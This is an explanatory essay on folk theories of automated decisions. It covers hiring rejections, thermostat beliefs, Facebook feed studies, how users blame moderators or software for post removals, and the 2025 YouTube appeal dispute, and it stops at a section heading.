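# Folk theories of automated decisions and public demand for AI oversight

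## Folk theories and the three kinds of decision-maker

Folk theories of automated decisions are ordinary people's informal explanations of how organisations use software to make decisions about them. People then act on these explanations. Platforms remove posts, employers turn down applicants and agencies stop benefits, often without showing how they reached the decision, so the people affected have to guess. Researchers study these guesses because they may affect how much people trust an organisation and what they want governments to regulate.

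A woman applies for an office job and four days later gets an email rejecting her. At least three things could have happened. A model trained on past applications may have given her CV a low score. A filter that drops everyone with less than two years of experience may have rejected her because she entered one year on the form. Or a tired recruiter may have rejected her after looking at her CV for ten seconds at the end of the afternoon.

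A rejection email can read the same whether the decision came from a recruiter, a fixed rule or an AI. *Rejecting a candidate*, a help page that the recruitment software company Kula updated in November 2026, covers rejection by a recruiter, by a "knockout" question on the form and by an AI score below a threshold. The employer can attach a template email to each, and if it attaches none, the candidate hears nothing. At Bowdoin College in Maine, staff choose between the reasons "Does not meet job qualifications" and "Not selected", but the two emails shown in the college's *Email Notifications to Candidates Not Selected* are identical, and both are signed with the recruiter's name. The University of Maryland's *Emailing Applicants* describes a rejection email that the system automatically sends to people who miss the minimum qualifications. A hiring official can send the same email to anyone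 else not yet interviewed.

Timing may not help her either. Workday's *Steps*, a 2024 guide for administrators, explains how to delay a rejection so that it does not arrive straight after the application. SAP's *Creating Rejection Screening Questions* says that employers using SmartRecruiters, another hiring product, can send a knockout rejection after one hour, two days or five days. The employer's own records may be much clearer. Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* says that the employer chooses the delay, wording and sender's address for an automatic rejection, while the candidate's internal profile shows that "Ashby Bot" archived the application. These manuals show what employers can do, but not how often they do it. Some employers give reasons for a rejection, which SAP recommends and Freshteam's *Auto-reject candidates based on custom knockout questions* describes as an optional setting.

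### What counts as a folk theory

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) called such a theory "folk" because a social group shares it and its members picked it up from everyday experience or from each other. He called it a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar cases, allows predictions and guides behaviour. He contrasted folk theories with the institutional theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and experiments. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) defines a folk theory as a lay, socially constructed idea of how a platform works, which people use to decide what to do there. This version is now common in computing research. If the rejected applicant concludes that software could not read her two-column CV and reformats it, and other job-seekers share her conclusion, she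 has a folk theory in both senses.

People can hold different folk theories about the same system. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous cars, cites research on Spotify in which some listeners thought of the recommendation algorithm as a social being that watched them, while others thought of it as a machine they could train. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, whatever the education of the person giving it. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Lin also finds some truth in each misconception he discusses, since people take a real feature of the system and treat it as an explanation of the whole.

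A mental model is close to a folk theory, and the difference is partly one of research tradition. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe a mental model as a structured representation that lets a person work out what a system would do if the inputs changed. Researchers can therefore score a mental model by asking the person for predictions. Folk theories are looser and broader, and include beliefs about a company's motives. "They only bought that software to save money" is part of a folk theory of hiring, but it is very little help in predicting what will happen to any one application. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, and list the boundary between them as an open question.

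Popowski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People did best when they recognised the concept behind the ranking, when it formed a single idea, and when the algorithm applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance. Some algorithms built on large language models (the learned models behind chatbots) met all three conditions, while some that counted terms did not. So the simple rules in a decision process are not necessarily easier for people to predict than the learned models.

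A misconception is a single false belief, while a folk theory is broader and may contain misconceptions or be right. As an example of a misconception, Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who thinks an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's "ignore" list. The programmer may therefore send sensitive data to another company.

Being unaware of an algorithm is different from having a false theory about it. DeVito notes that people start theorising only when they have at least some awareness that an algorithm is involved. An applicant who never wonders how the company rejected her has no theory, true or false. Surveys can blur this difference. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, asked 2,106 people in the Netherlands in 2019 to mark five statements about algorithms in the media as true or false.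 About 54% said it was true that algorithms are completely independent of human influence. But the researchers counted "false" as the right answer to all five, so a respondent with no opinion and a habit of agreeing would be recorded as having five misconceptions. Among those who did get all five wrong, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, against 20% of those who got none wrong. Some of them probably held these beliefs, but others may never have thought about the statements before the survey.

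### The thermostat study

Kempton studied home heating. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general and 12 people in more depth about heating, and examined automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey houses. He found two folk theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at one rate, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat flow. One interviewee, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared it to stepping on a gas pedal.

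Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He based this rough estimate on residents of 38 houses in Wales, 43 college students in Massachusetts and his 12 interviewees.

The valve theory is wrong, but it often led people to act sensibly. People who hold it turn the heat up in cold weather, which makes sense in many houses because the outlying rooms get colder. When they come home to a cold house, they turn the dial well past the usual setting and lower it later. The furnace does not heat the house any faster, but they do feel comfortable sooner, because their clothes and the walls are still cold when the air first reaches its normal temperature. The valve theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, although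 the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls and roof. One woman's husband held the feedback theory, which is correct, but wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again.

The valve theory had drawbacks too. It led people to keep adjusting the dial, and anyone who forgot to turn it back down wasted fuel. Kempton is perhaps a little generous to it, since a chilly person who holds the feedback theory can also turn the dial up for a while. His evidence on behaviour is also weaker than his evidence on belief. He could not interview the New Jersey families, and he concedes that constant adjustments might come from a domestic dispute about the temperature. Still, his comparison shows that a theory's accuracy about a mechanism and its usefulness to the person who holds it are separate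 questions.

Bill's case has two more lessons for automated decisions. First, what people do depends on their values as well as on their beliefs about the machine. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes held back because it felt "sinful", and then he behaved just like someone who held the opposite theory. Second, a single explanation may not correct a folk theory for good, although Bill is only one case. During the interview he worked out a version of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, but seven months later he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

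The comparison is limited because a person with a thermostat soon finds out whether the room is warm, while an applicant who reformats her CV and gets an interview at the next company cannot tell whether the new format made a difference. She can therefore keep believing her theory even if it is neither true nor useful.

### Three decision sources and their mixtures

A decision source is whatever produced a decision. There are three basic kinds:

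- A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. "AI" means a learned model in what follows, unless a source uses the word otherwise.
- A fixed rule is a criterion that people write and that software or staff then apply, such as a cut-off or a keyword filter.
- A human is a person who judges the individual case.

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line between learned models and fixed rules. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a key characteristic of an AI system is its capability to infer, and the term should not cover systems that execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". The line is hard to apply. The law blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in how the Commission's draft guidelines sorted their examples. Fixed rules can also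 look like judgement to an outsider. For example, Ashby lets an employer reject answers "similar to" a chosen text, so an applicant who writes "local" matches a filter for "localization".

Many processes combine these kinds of decision-maker. If a model scored the applicant's CV, somebody at the company still chose the cutoff below which the software rejects people, so a learned model and a fixed rule produced the decision together. In other processes, a model flags a case and a human confirms it, or a rule selects which cases go to the model. SAP describes a recruiter filtering candidates by their answers and rejecting the whole batch, so the human rejects candidates whom a rule selected.

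The hardest mixture to classify is a human signing off a model's score. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a person who clicks "approve" without looking may not count as meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes a finding by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that many employers using automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, and adds that these employers do not realise it.

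The EU definition depends on the kind of software, while the UK test depends on whether a human took a real part in the decision. If the two-year filter rejected the applicant and she says that AI did it, she is wrong about the software. But she may be right that no human considered her, which is what matters for her rights under the UK test.

A person's belief about which source produced a decision is a source attribution, and it is a misattribution if it does not match the actual source. Attributions are awkward to score when the source is a mixture of AI and human. If a model flagged a case and a human confirmed it, a person who answers "AI" is partly right, but a survey that offers only "AI" or "human" cannot record that.

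### Detection, decision and appeal

A case can also pass through several stages, each handled by a different kind of decision-maker. Suppose a platform's model flags a post as harassment, a moderator reads it and removes it, and the platform then automatically rejects the user's appeal under a fixed rule because it came a day late. If the user complains that AI removed her post, she is only partly right, because the model flagged it but the moderator decided to remove it. A complaint that no human looked at her appeal would be accurate.

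Automated detection means that software found the case, while an automated decision means that software settled it without a human. Some tools do both at once, such as Kula's Fraud Detector, which can reject a candidate on its first automatic check. The two stages can also be hard to separate when a human has the final say. If a model ranks 800 applications and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the ranking has in effect settled the other 750. *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the ICO's draft guidance proposes a broad legal meaning of "decision".

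At the appeal stage, human review means that someone with the power to change the outcome examines the case. A support agent who can only repeat the decision does not provide human review.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that folk theories distort public demand for AI oversight depends on a chain of five premises.

1. People rarely see the decision source. The rejection emails show how this can happen in hiring. Section 2 takes up what people know about systems they cannot see, and section 7 covers notices that do name the source.
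2. They infer the source from signs. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected AI behind comments with a human label because the writing seemed too polished, and others saw a human behind comments with an AI label because of typos or emotional language. Those were judgements about texts. Section 3 looks at the signs people use for decisions.
3. The inference errs in systematic ways, so that the mistakes lean in one direction and do not simply scatter. Section 4 tests this for social media, and section 5 for hiring, credit, schools and public benefits.
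4. The believed source changes trust, complaints and policy preferences. The evidence on trust is in section 6, on complaints in section 7 and on policy preferences in section 8.
5. Public demand therefore differs from the informed baseline, meaning what the same people would ask for if they knew who or what decided. Section 9 tests this.

The last step does not necessarily follow from the others. Mistakes in one field may offset mistakes in another, and a person's values may lead her to make the same demand whoever or whatever made the decision. The applicant might want a right to an explanation from any employer that rejects her, however it decides. She could then be wrong every time about who decided and still ask her government for the same thing she would ask for if she knew.

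## What interviews and surveys show about how people explain unseen systems

In the mid-2010s many Facebook users had no theory about the algorithm that chose which posts they saw, because they did not know that it existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about the News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that Facebook's software made for each user's home page. The researchers asked each person whether a public story shared by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They expected to see Sarah's story, and if they missed a friend's post they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

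The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show people everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week, next to the posts that had reached their feed. Some people realised that they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had believed that a friend was deliberately keeping posts from them because they were not close. All of these people had mistaken the software's filtering for a friend's choice, which is the reverse of blaming AI for a recruiter's decision.

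### Noticing that software is involved

The other 15 people knew about the filter, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared. Seven reasoned that Facebook had so much material that something had to be choosing between posts. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Those who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest, though a few very heavy users may account for much of that gap. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew.

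People noticed the software when they could compare its results and try things out. Someone who receives a single rejection email or benefit decision can't do either.

The sample was small and local, and about half the participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois. Even with a random sample of 40 people, the true share of Facebook users who did not know about the filter could have been anywhere from just under half to more than three-quarters. Many more people may also have learned about the filter since the study.

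Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry at first when they saw the posts the filter had hidden, especially those from family and close friends. But when they could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden", and by the end of the study more than half had come to appreciate the filter. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by changing the sort order or being choosier about what they liked. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

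Learning that software chose their posts changed what most participants did more than how they felt. FeedVis itself may have partly reassured them, because it let them see that many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and chatter between other people. Just being told that "an algorithm selects your posts" would not have reassured them in that way. The ten people who did not answer the email may also have been less content than those who did.

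In the Dutch survey that Zarouali and colleagues ran in 2019, 53.66% of respondents called algorithms completely independent of human influence. These respondents apparently left humans out of their explanations, the opposite mistake from that of the unaware Facebook users, who had left out the software. The sample was far larger and matched the Dutch population on age, gender, education and region, although only 35% of the people contacted took part. The survey's weak point is its questionnaire. The other four statements were that algorithms are always neutral and free of bias (53% said "true"), that they can solve every problem in society (44%), that they reason as well as humans do (54%), and that they will replace human workers in the media (64%).

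Because "false" was the right answer to all five statements, people who tend to disagree score better than their knowledge warrants, and people who tend to agree score worse. Someone who knows nothing about algorithms but distrusts words like "completely", "always" and "every" would get three of the five right. The format may also exaggerate differences between groups. Among people with little education, 59% said that algorithms can solve every problem in society, compared with 21% of the highly educated. If less educated respondents also agree more readily with statements in general, as survey researchers often find, some of that gap has nothing to do with algorithms. Including a few true statements would have helped to separate knowledge from a general tendency to agree or disagree.

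The average number of wrong answers per person should equal the sum of the five shares, which is 2.68, but the researchers report an average of 2.31 and do not explain the difference.

Some of the answers the survey counted as correct are now harder to defend. The statement about media workers was a forecast, and Zarouali and colleagues warned that it might not remain a misconception. The statement about reasoning was easy to mark false in 2019 but is much harder to mark false in 2026. Marking the statement about human influence false is easier to defend, since people still choose what a model trains on and what it is for. But that statement is ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that some algorithms make decisions with no human involved, so a respondent who answered "true" because she thought nobody looks at each case may have been right about the system she had in mind. The 53.66% is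 therefore poor evidence that people misjudge who makes particular decisions.

### Building a theory

Eslami and colleagues published the theories that people voiced while using FeedVis separately, in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). There were ten, and Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives an example of each:

| Theory | What the user believed |
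|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people in the same group as you, such as a rugby club |
| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you reshare |
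| Control panel | Hiding things teaches the feed to leave them out |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly can bury everyone else |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and can tell, for instance, what your politics are |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts |

Most of these theories are simple rules with one or two factors, while Facebook at the time used close to 100,000 factors to choose posts. Only the Eye of Providence theory resembles a system that infers things about its users, and it treats Facebook as almost supernatural. So people who correctly say that "an algorithm" decided may still be picturing something more like a fixed rule than a learned model. If they then ask for "the rule" to be published, it may not exist in that form.

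The researchers deliberately gave FeedVis what they call "seams", visible hints about how the automation works. People who saw these hints quickly developed theories and based their plans on those theories. The theories were not necessarily accurate, and many were of no practical use. When asked how they would change their feeds, people relied on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Each involves an obvious action, such as liking a cousin's posts or hiding a horoscope. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

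For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 on and around the campus of a Midwestern university to find out where such theories come from. Each person talked about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook for 12, Instagram for ten and Twitter for six. The interviewer made a card for each factor the person thought might affect who saw their posts, and asked them to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. The interviewer then added cards with factors from earlier research and asked the person to revise the arrangement.

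About 89% of participants based their explanations on what they had noticed while using the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. An exchange student decided that Instagram ignored location because friends in Singapore appeared in the feed as much as friends in the United States. Another participant suspected that likes and comments drove the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same. People also reasoned from what they believed were the company's interests. One assumed that Instagram promoted celebrities because it made money from them.

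These methods are sensible, but they can easily leave people somewhat confident in a wrong explanation. The Reddit post may have been based on someone else's hunch, in which case the boyfriend's confirmation added very little. A belief about what a company wants is difficult to disprove because it can explain almost any outcome.

DeVito and colleagues judged that 61% of the participants held theories they were willing to change, while 29% held rigid ones. One participant said they understood only 10 to 20% of how the News Feed worked, and used three times as many factors after seeing the extra cards. The people with rigid theories had mostly extrapolated from their own observations of the platform. There were only eight of them, but if the same holds for people who receive automated decisions, those who worked out an explanation on their own may be the hardest to persuade with a notice or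 a press release.

The card exercise may prompt people to invent theories they didn't hold before. Someone who has never thought about how Instagram chooses an audience will probably still arrange the cards when a researcher asks, and the result looks like a theory. One participant tripled the number of factors within an hour, which suggests that some of these theories formed during the interview. This matters for public demand because people are unlikely to have gone to a regulator over a belief they formed only when an interviewer asked.

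Researchers can study folk theories with much larger samples. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds answers that tend to go together, to group the metaphors into broader theories in a sample of 1,547 people, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. This approach avoids relying on a few dozen students, but it doesn't show in detail how any one person arrived at a belief.

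### Whom people blame when a platform removes a post

When a platform takes down something people wrote, they have a grievance and usually want to know who is responsible, whereas a friend's missing post is easy to overlook. Three surveys and one set of interviews asked people about having their own posts taken down.

West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 users who had been through content moderation, and examined their folk theories and how they sought redress. She argues that platforms should use moderation to educate users instead of punishing them. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 reports that users sent to the campaigning website Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017. These users had sought out a site about censorship to complain, and the researchers say they were probably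 more aggrieved than the average user.

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had recently disappeared. Their software collected 10,000 recent posts from randomly chosen communities, waited three hours, checked which posts were gone, and invited their writers to take part. They repeated this for a week. About 8% of those invited replied, which left 907 usable responses, 81% of them from men. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, sexual or gender minorities. All of them had lost a post or an account in the previous year for reasons they disagreed with.

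Many people did not know what they had done wrong, let alone who had decided. In the Onlinecensorship.org reports, 108 of the 380 users were unsure which post had led to the platform's action, and only 190 were confident that they understood the action. Suzor and colleagues judged that 214 users explained the decision by guessing at the platform's motives. Since 190 and 214 add up to 404, at least 24 users must have been both confident and guessing, so even the confident users may not have been right.

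On Reddit, 37% of the 849 people who gave written answers did not understand why their post had been removed. Only 18% wrote that the removal was appropriate, and some of those were self-described trolls who had expected it. On a separate question put to everyone, about 24% agreed that the removal was fair and 60% disagreed. The 18% figure is lower partly because it counts only people who said so without being asked.

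A further 42% of the Reddit users had not noticed the removal until the researchers messaged them, so many of the explanations Jhaver and colleagues recorded were ones people had only just thought of. Users were more likely to consider the removal fair if they had noticed it earlier or had received an explanation for it.

Users most often suspected biased people. Of the 380 users in the Onlinecensorship.org data, 96 (25%) suspected a political motive, and they came from every political side. A conservative thought Facebook's young staff could not tell what offended them personally from what was really offensive. A feminist suspected that one or more male moderators were hostile to women and minorities. Both could be right about their own cases, since platforms employ many moderators, but neither had the information to check, so each could assume a familiar opponent was responsible. Suzor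 and colleagues also cite a conference paper in which West found that users frequently blamed biased moderators and undue outside influence. Reddit users likewise complained that moderators punished them for their opinions. They had a more definite target for their suspicion, because volunteers run each Reddit community and set many of its rules.

Some people also blamed other users or governments. A Syrian activist believed supporters of Assad and Putin were reporting posts in bulk. A Turkish user thought President Erdogan had an army of paid agents who did the same, and accused Facebook of siding with tyrants. Seventeen people suspected a shadowban, in which a platform hides someone's posts without saying so.

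Relatively few people brought up software. Fifty of the 380 (13%) believed that an algorithm or some automatic process had moderated their post, and 4% of the written answers on Reddit complained about automated tools. These figures come from the researchers' reading of what people wrote, so they exclude anyone who suspected a machine but wrote about something else. They are still some evidence against the idea that people reflexively blame AI. In both surveys, people who volunteered a culprit named a person with an agenda more often than software.

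A Reddit user who blames a "bot" may also be right even if no AI was involved. Moderators there can set up tools that follow fixed rules, acting when a post matches a known pattern such as a keyword. Jhaver and colleagues asked the 360 people who had received an explanation who they thought had sent it. Half said a bot, 20% said a human moderator and 29% were unsure. Their answers had no measurable relationship with how fair they thought the removal was. The researchers suggest this is because human moderators often paste in standard text too. But the question was only about who sent the message, and a bot can deliver a decision that a human made.

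Some users blamed both software and people. In the Onlinecensorship.org reports, users who suspected an algorithm often thought that hostile groups were exploiting it by sending enough complaints to trigger an automatic removal. A Black Instagram user whom Mayworm and colleagues interviewed had the same theory about losing a post about Black Lives Matter. She believed that Instagram removes any post that gets a certain number of reports, and that bigoted users take advantage of this rule.

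Software was more prominent in these interviews than in the earlier surveys. Facebook had removed a transgender man's photographs of his surgery for nudity, although its nudity rules expressly allow such pictures. He reasoned that no company could have a human check every post, and concluded that the automatic system could not tell his pictures from forbidden ones. The change may reflect the growth of automated moderation since 2017. It may equally come from who took part or from the interviewers' questions about how moderation works, and interviews with 24 people can't separate these explanations.

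The participants also blamed the companies' rules and values. Mayworm and colleagues use the term "platform spirit" for a user's sense of what a platform is supposed to be for, formed from its public statements, features and conduct. One Black user saw LinkedIn offer Black Lives Matter profile banners, then saw posts on the subject disappear, including her own. She concluded that the company's support was superficial. According to the researchers, a poor opinion of a platform shapes a user's folk theory, which then makes the opinion worse. This is plausible, and it would help to explain why a correction from the company might not work. But the interviews took place after the removals, so we cannot tell from them whether the opinion or the theory came first.

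People can hold a strong folk theory and act on it every day without ever asking a government for anything. Many of these participants wrote in code, misspelling words that they thought would trigger the software, and others posted less or left. The researchers note that participants did not emphasise any wish to help run the platforms or organise resistance. West's respondents did seek redress, but from the platforms.

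### Checking theories against the systems

Hardly any of this research compares what people believed with what actually happened. When participants asked DeVito and colleagues whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they did not know. Suzor and colleagues had no way to verify their users' claims of hidden moderation, and Jhaver and colleagues did not check whether the Reddit removals were legitimate. FeedVis is a partial exception because it established that Facebook had left out particular posts, though not why. Even a successful check would soon go out of date. DeVito points out that platforms keep changing how they distribute content and give users few signs of the changes, so a theory can work once and then fail.

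Researchers can get around this by building the system themselves. *The Illusion of Control* used an experimental feed with control settings, some of which worked and some of which did not. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often took responsibility. This casts some doubt on the more positive results from FeedVis. FeedVis participants felt more in control after they began adjusting their settings and likes, but nobody tested whether the adjustments had the effects they imagined.

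Most of the evidence concerns social media, much of it feeds, where people see hundreds of results a week and lose little by guessing wrong about how the system works. Applicants for jobs or benefits see very few results and may lose a great deal. Much of the fieldwork also dates from before 2020, when few people had knowingly talked to a machine-learning model. Daily use of chatbots may since have given people a quite different picture of what software can do.

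Mayworm and colleagues argue that a folk theory's accuracy matters less than the fact that people felt the need for one. Users can recognise that a platform treats them badly without understanding its code, and their theories can help the company find the feature that is hurting them. In one supporting case, a nonbinary participant whose topless selfie Instagram had removed believed that the nudity rules themselves discriminated against trans and nonbinary people. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation by Instagram's owner, Meta, later overturned the removal of posts by two similar users. It also recommended that Meta clarify its policy to avoid imposing discriminatory views of the body on such users.

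The argument works well for finding out that something is wrong, but less well for choosing a remedy. If the written rule is at fault, a human moderator who applies it faithfully will remove the same selfie. If the software misreads a rule that allows surgery photographs, a human reviewer could put the photographs back. If hostile users are triggering removals by reporting posts, the platform needs to change how it counts reports. All three users whose posts were removed could reasonably say the platform treated them unfairly, but a law requiring human review of every removal would help the second much more reliably than the first.

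## The signs people read as proof of AI, a rule or a human

People trying to work out what went wrong with a decision usually have only the notice and the circumstances to go on. When they conclude that a machine was responsible, they often cite six signs: a fast reply, template wording, missed context, different results in similar cases, the scale of the operation, and having no one to contact. All six came up in October and November 2025, when video creators accused YouTube of letting AI remove their work and reject their appeals.

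### The YouTube dispute

On 26 October 2025 Rich White, who makes technology videos as CyberCPU Tech, noticed that YouTube had taken down his guide to installing Windows 11 without a Microsoft account. The next day, according to Red Hot Cyber's *If you install Windows 11, you can die!* (2025), YouTube removed his video about installing Windows 11 on unsupported computers. YouTube cited its policy on harmful or dangerous content, which covers behaviour that risks "serious physical harm or death". The channels Britec09 and Hrutkay Mods reported similar trouble.

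White appealed both removals and quickly lost. PC Gamer's *A YouTuber claims they've had two Windows 11 local account and hardware* says YouTube took 45 minutes to reject the first appeal and five minutes for the second. Red Hot Cyber gives 10 to 20 minutes for the first and less than a minute for the second, and quotes White as reasoning that an algorithm must have decided, because nobody can watch a 17-minute video in 60 seconds.

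White first blamed AI. In Windows Central's *YouTube removes Windows 11 Microsoft account bypass video*, he says that AI flagged the video and denied the appeal, and that the support agent he wrote to was a chatbot posing as a person. "There's simply no reasoning with a calculator," he added. He then blamed Microsoft, which had recently been closing the loopholes that his videos explained. Red Hot Cyber reports that he later backed away from that theory too, because he had no evidence for it. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 videos demonstrating account and hardware requirements bypass purged from YouTube creator's channel* quotes his complaint that YouTube would not tell him what he had done wrong, so he had to "make assumptions and guess".

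About a week after the first removal, YouTube restored both videos. It told White that the "initial action" was "not the result of automation". Low End Mac (2025) asked whether this meant the removal, the rejected appeal or both. *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials*, on It's FOSS, noted the same ambiguity but rejected the denial anyway, arguing that no human could have seen a risk of death in a Windows tutorial. Another It's FOSS page reports that YouTube denied automation at both stages. YouTube did not explain how human reviewers had repeatedly made the same mistake.

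Outsiders cannot check the denial. YouTube's internal records might show who opened White's case, when, and what they looked at, but White saw only the messages. Even if the denial is true, software may have played a large part in what happened. According to YouTube's help page on reviewing content, in most cases its software flags a video and a trained reviewer then decides, while the software decides alone only when it has "a high degree of confidence". If a model flagged White's tutorial and a reviewer confirmed the flag after a glance, YouTube could say that automation did not make the decision, and White could still say that no human had really considered it. YouTube also promises on that page that a human will review every appeal, but this policy is not evidence of what happened in his case.

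In November the dispute spread to creators whose whole channels YouTube had terminated, often for spam. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes creators who lost their appeals within hours or minutes and received generic replies. One of the best-known cases involved Enderman, a technology channel with 350,000 subscribers. Its owner said an automated system had wrongly linked it to an unrelated banned account, and YouTube later reinstated the channel.

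TeamYouTube, YouTube's support account, told creators on 8 November that staff reviewed appeals manually, PPC Land reported. Five days later, YouTube said in a longer statement that its staff had looked again at hundreds of cases from social media, upheld the vast majority of the terminations and overturned "a handful". It also said that it had found no bugs, that software and humans moderated together, and that it used standard email templates to cope with the volume.

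Many creators were not persuaded, and PiunikaWeb (2025) called the fast rejections the symbol of the controversy. It also described a widely shared post in which one creator argued that YouTube had misled users about its use of AI and so might have broken the US law against deceptive business practices. Some people turned their guess about what was making the decisions into a demand. The petition *Stop YouTube Using AI for Content Moderation* (2025) asked YouTube, rather than a government, to bring in human oversight.

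### Speed of reply

A fast reply suggests a machine because people imagine that a human would need longer. Some older evidence suggests that people use speed in this way, though it concerns movement rather than correspondence. In the four studies in Morewedge, Preston and Wegner's *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, participants were more likely to credit animals, robots and animated figures with a mind when these moved at about the speed of a human than when they moved faster or slower. Nani Josh, an animator in the YouTube dispute who had lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers, reasoned in a similar way. In a post reproduced in Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*, he complained that YouTube had rejected his appeal in five minutes. He also complained that almost 30 days had passed without a human response, and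 he used both the quick rejection and the long wait to argue that AI was to blame.

Humans can also decide quickly. A reviewer with a long list of cases and a button for each standard reply may spend less than a minute per case. She can read the title of a 17-minute video, skim the transcript or look only at the part the software flagged, instead of watching the whole thing. She may also simply agree with the previous reviewer.

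A fixed rule can be as fast as a learned model. PPC Land explains that YouTube allows one appeal per terminated channel and automatically emails anyone who appeals again to say it has already rejected the appeal. YouTube can send that email without AI, because it only needs a record that the creator has appealed before. The rule can't explain what happened to White, whose appeals were his first against each removal, but it may account for some of the instant rejections that creators posted in November.

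Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a fast reply should change someone's mind. Call the chance of a one-minute reply from an automated process *a*, and the chance of one from a human *h*. If the two sources seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that a one-minute reply was automated is *a* / (*a* + *h*). Suppose that *a* is 0.9. The answer then depends almost entirely on *h*:

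| Chance that a human replies within a minute | How many times likelier a one-minute reply is from automation | Probability that the reply was automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 |

White's certainty fits the top row. He was probably right that automated systems are fast, and raising *a* from 0.9 to 1 would make little difference (in the middle row, the result would go from 0.75 to 0.77). If he was wrong, it was about the human, whom he pictured as a conscientious reviewer who watches the whole video. The percentages in the table are only illustrations, and creators can't find out the real ones.

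White's side has some merit, because a case has to wait until a reviewer is free. A human reply can arrive within a minute only if the queue is very short and the reviewer is quick, so *h* may be quite low even where reviewers spend only seconds on each case. But someone who believes YouTube's promise of human review should not start from even odds. If she gives automation a 20% chance beforehand, a one-minute reply raises it to 92% under the top row's assumption about humans, but only to 43% under the middle row's.

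The calculation also treats all automation as one thing. Suppose that a learned model, a fixed rule and a human are equally likely at the start, and that the chance of replying within a minute is 90% for the model, 90% for the rule and 30% for the human. If a reply arrives within a minute, the model and the rule each have a 43% probability of having sent it, and the human has 14%. The user would be right to think that the reply was probably automated, but attributing it to AI would more likely be wrong than right.

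A slow reply is weak evidence that a human made the decision. Employers can delay automatic rejections, so applicants may mistake software for a recruiter who took time to think.

### Template wording and missed context

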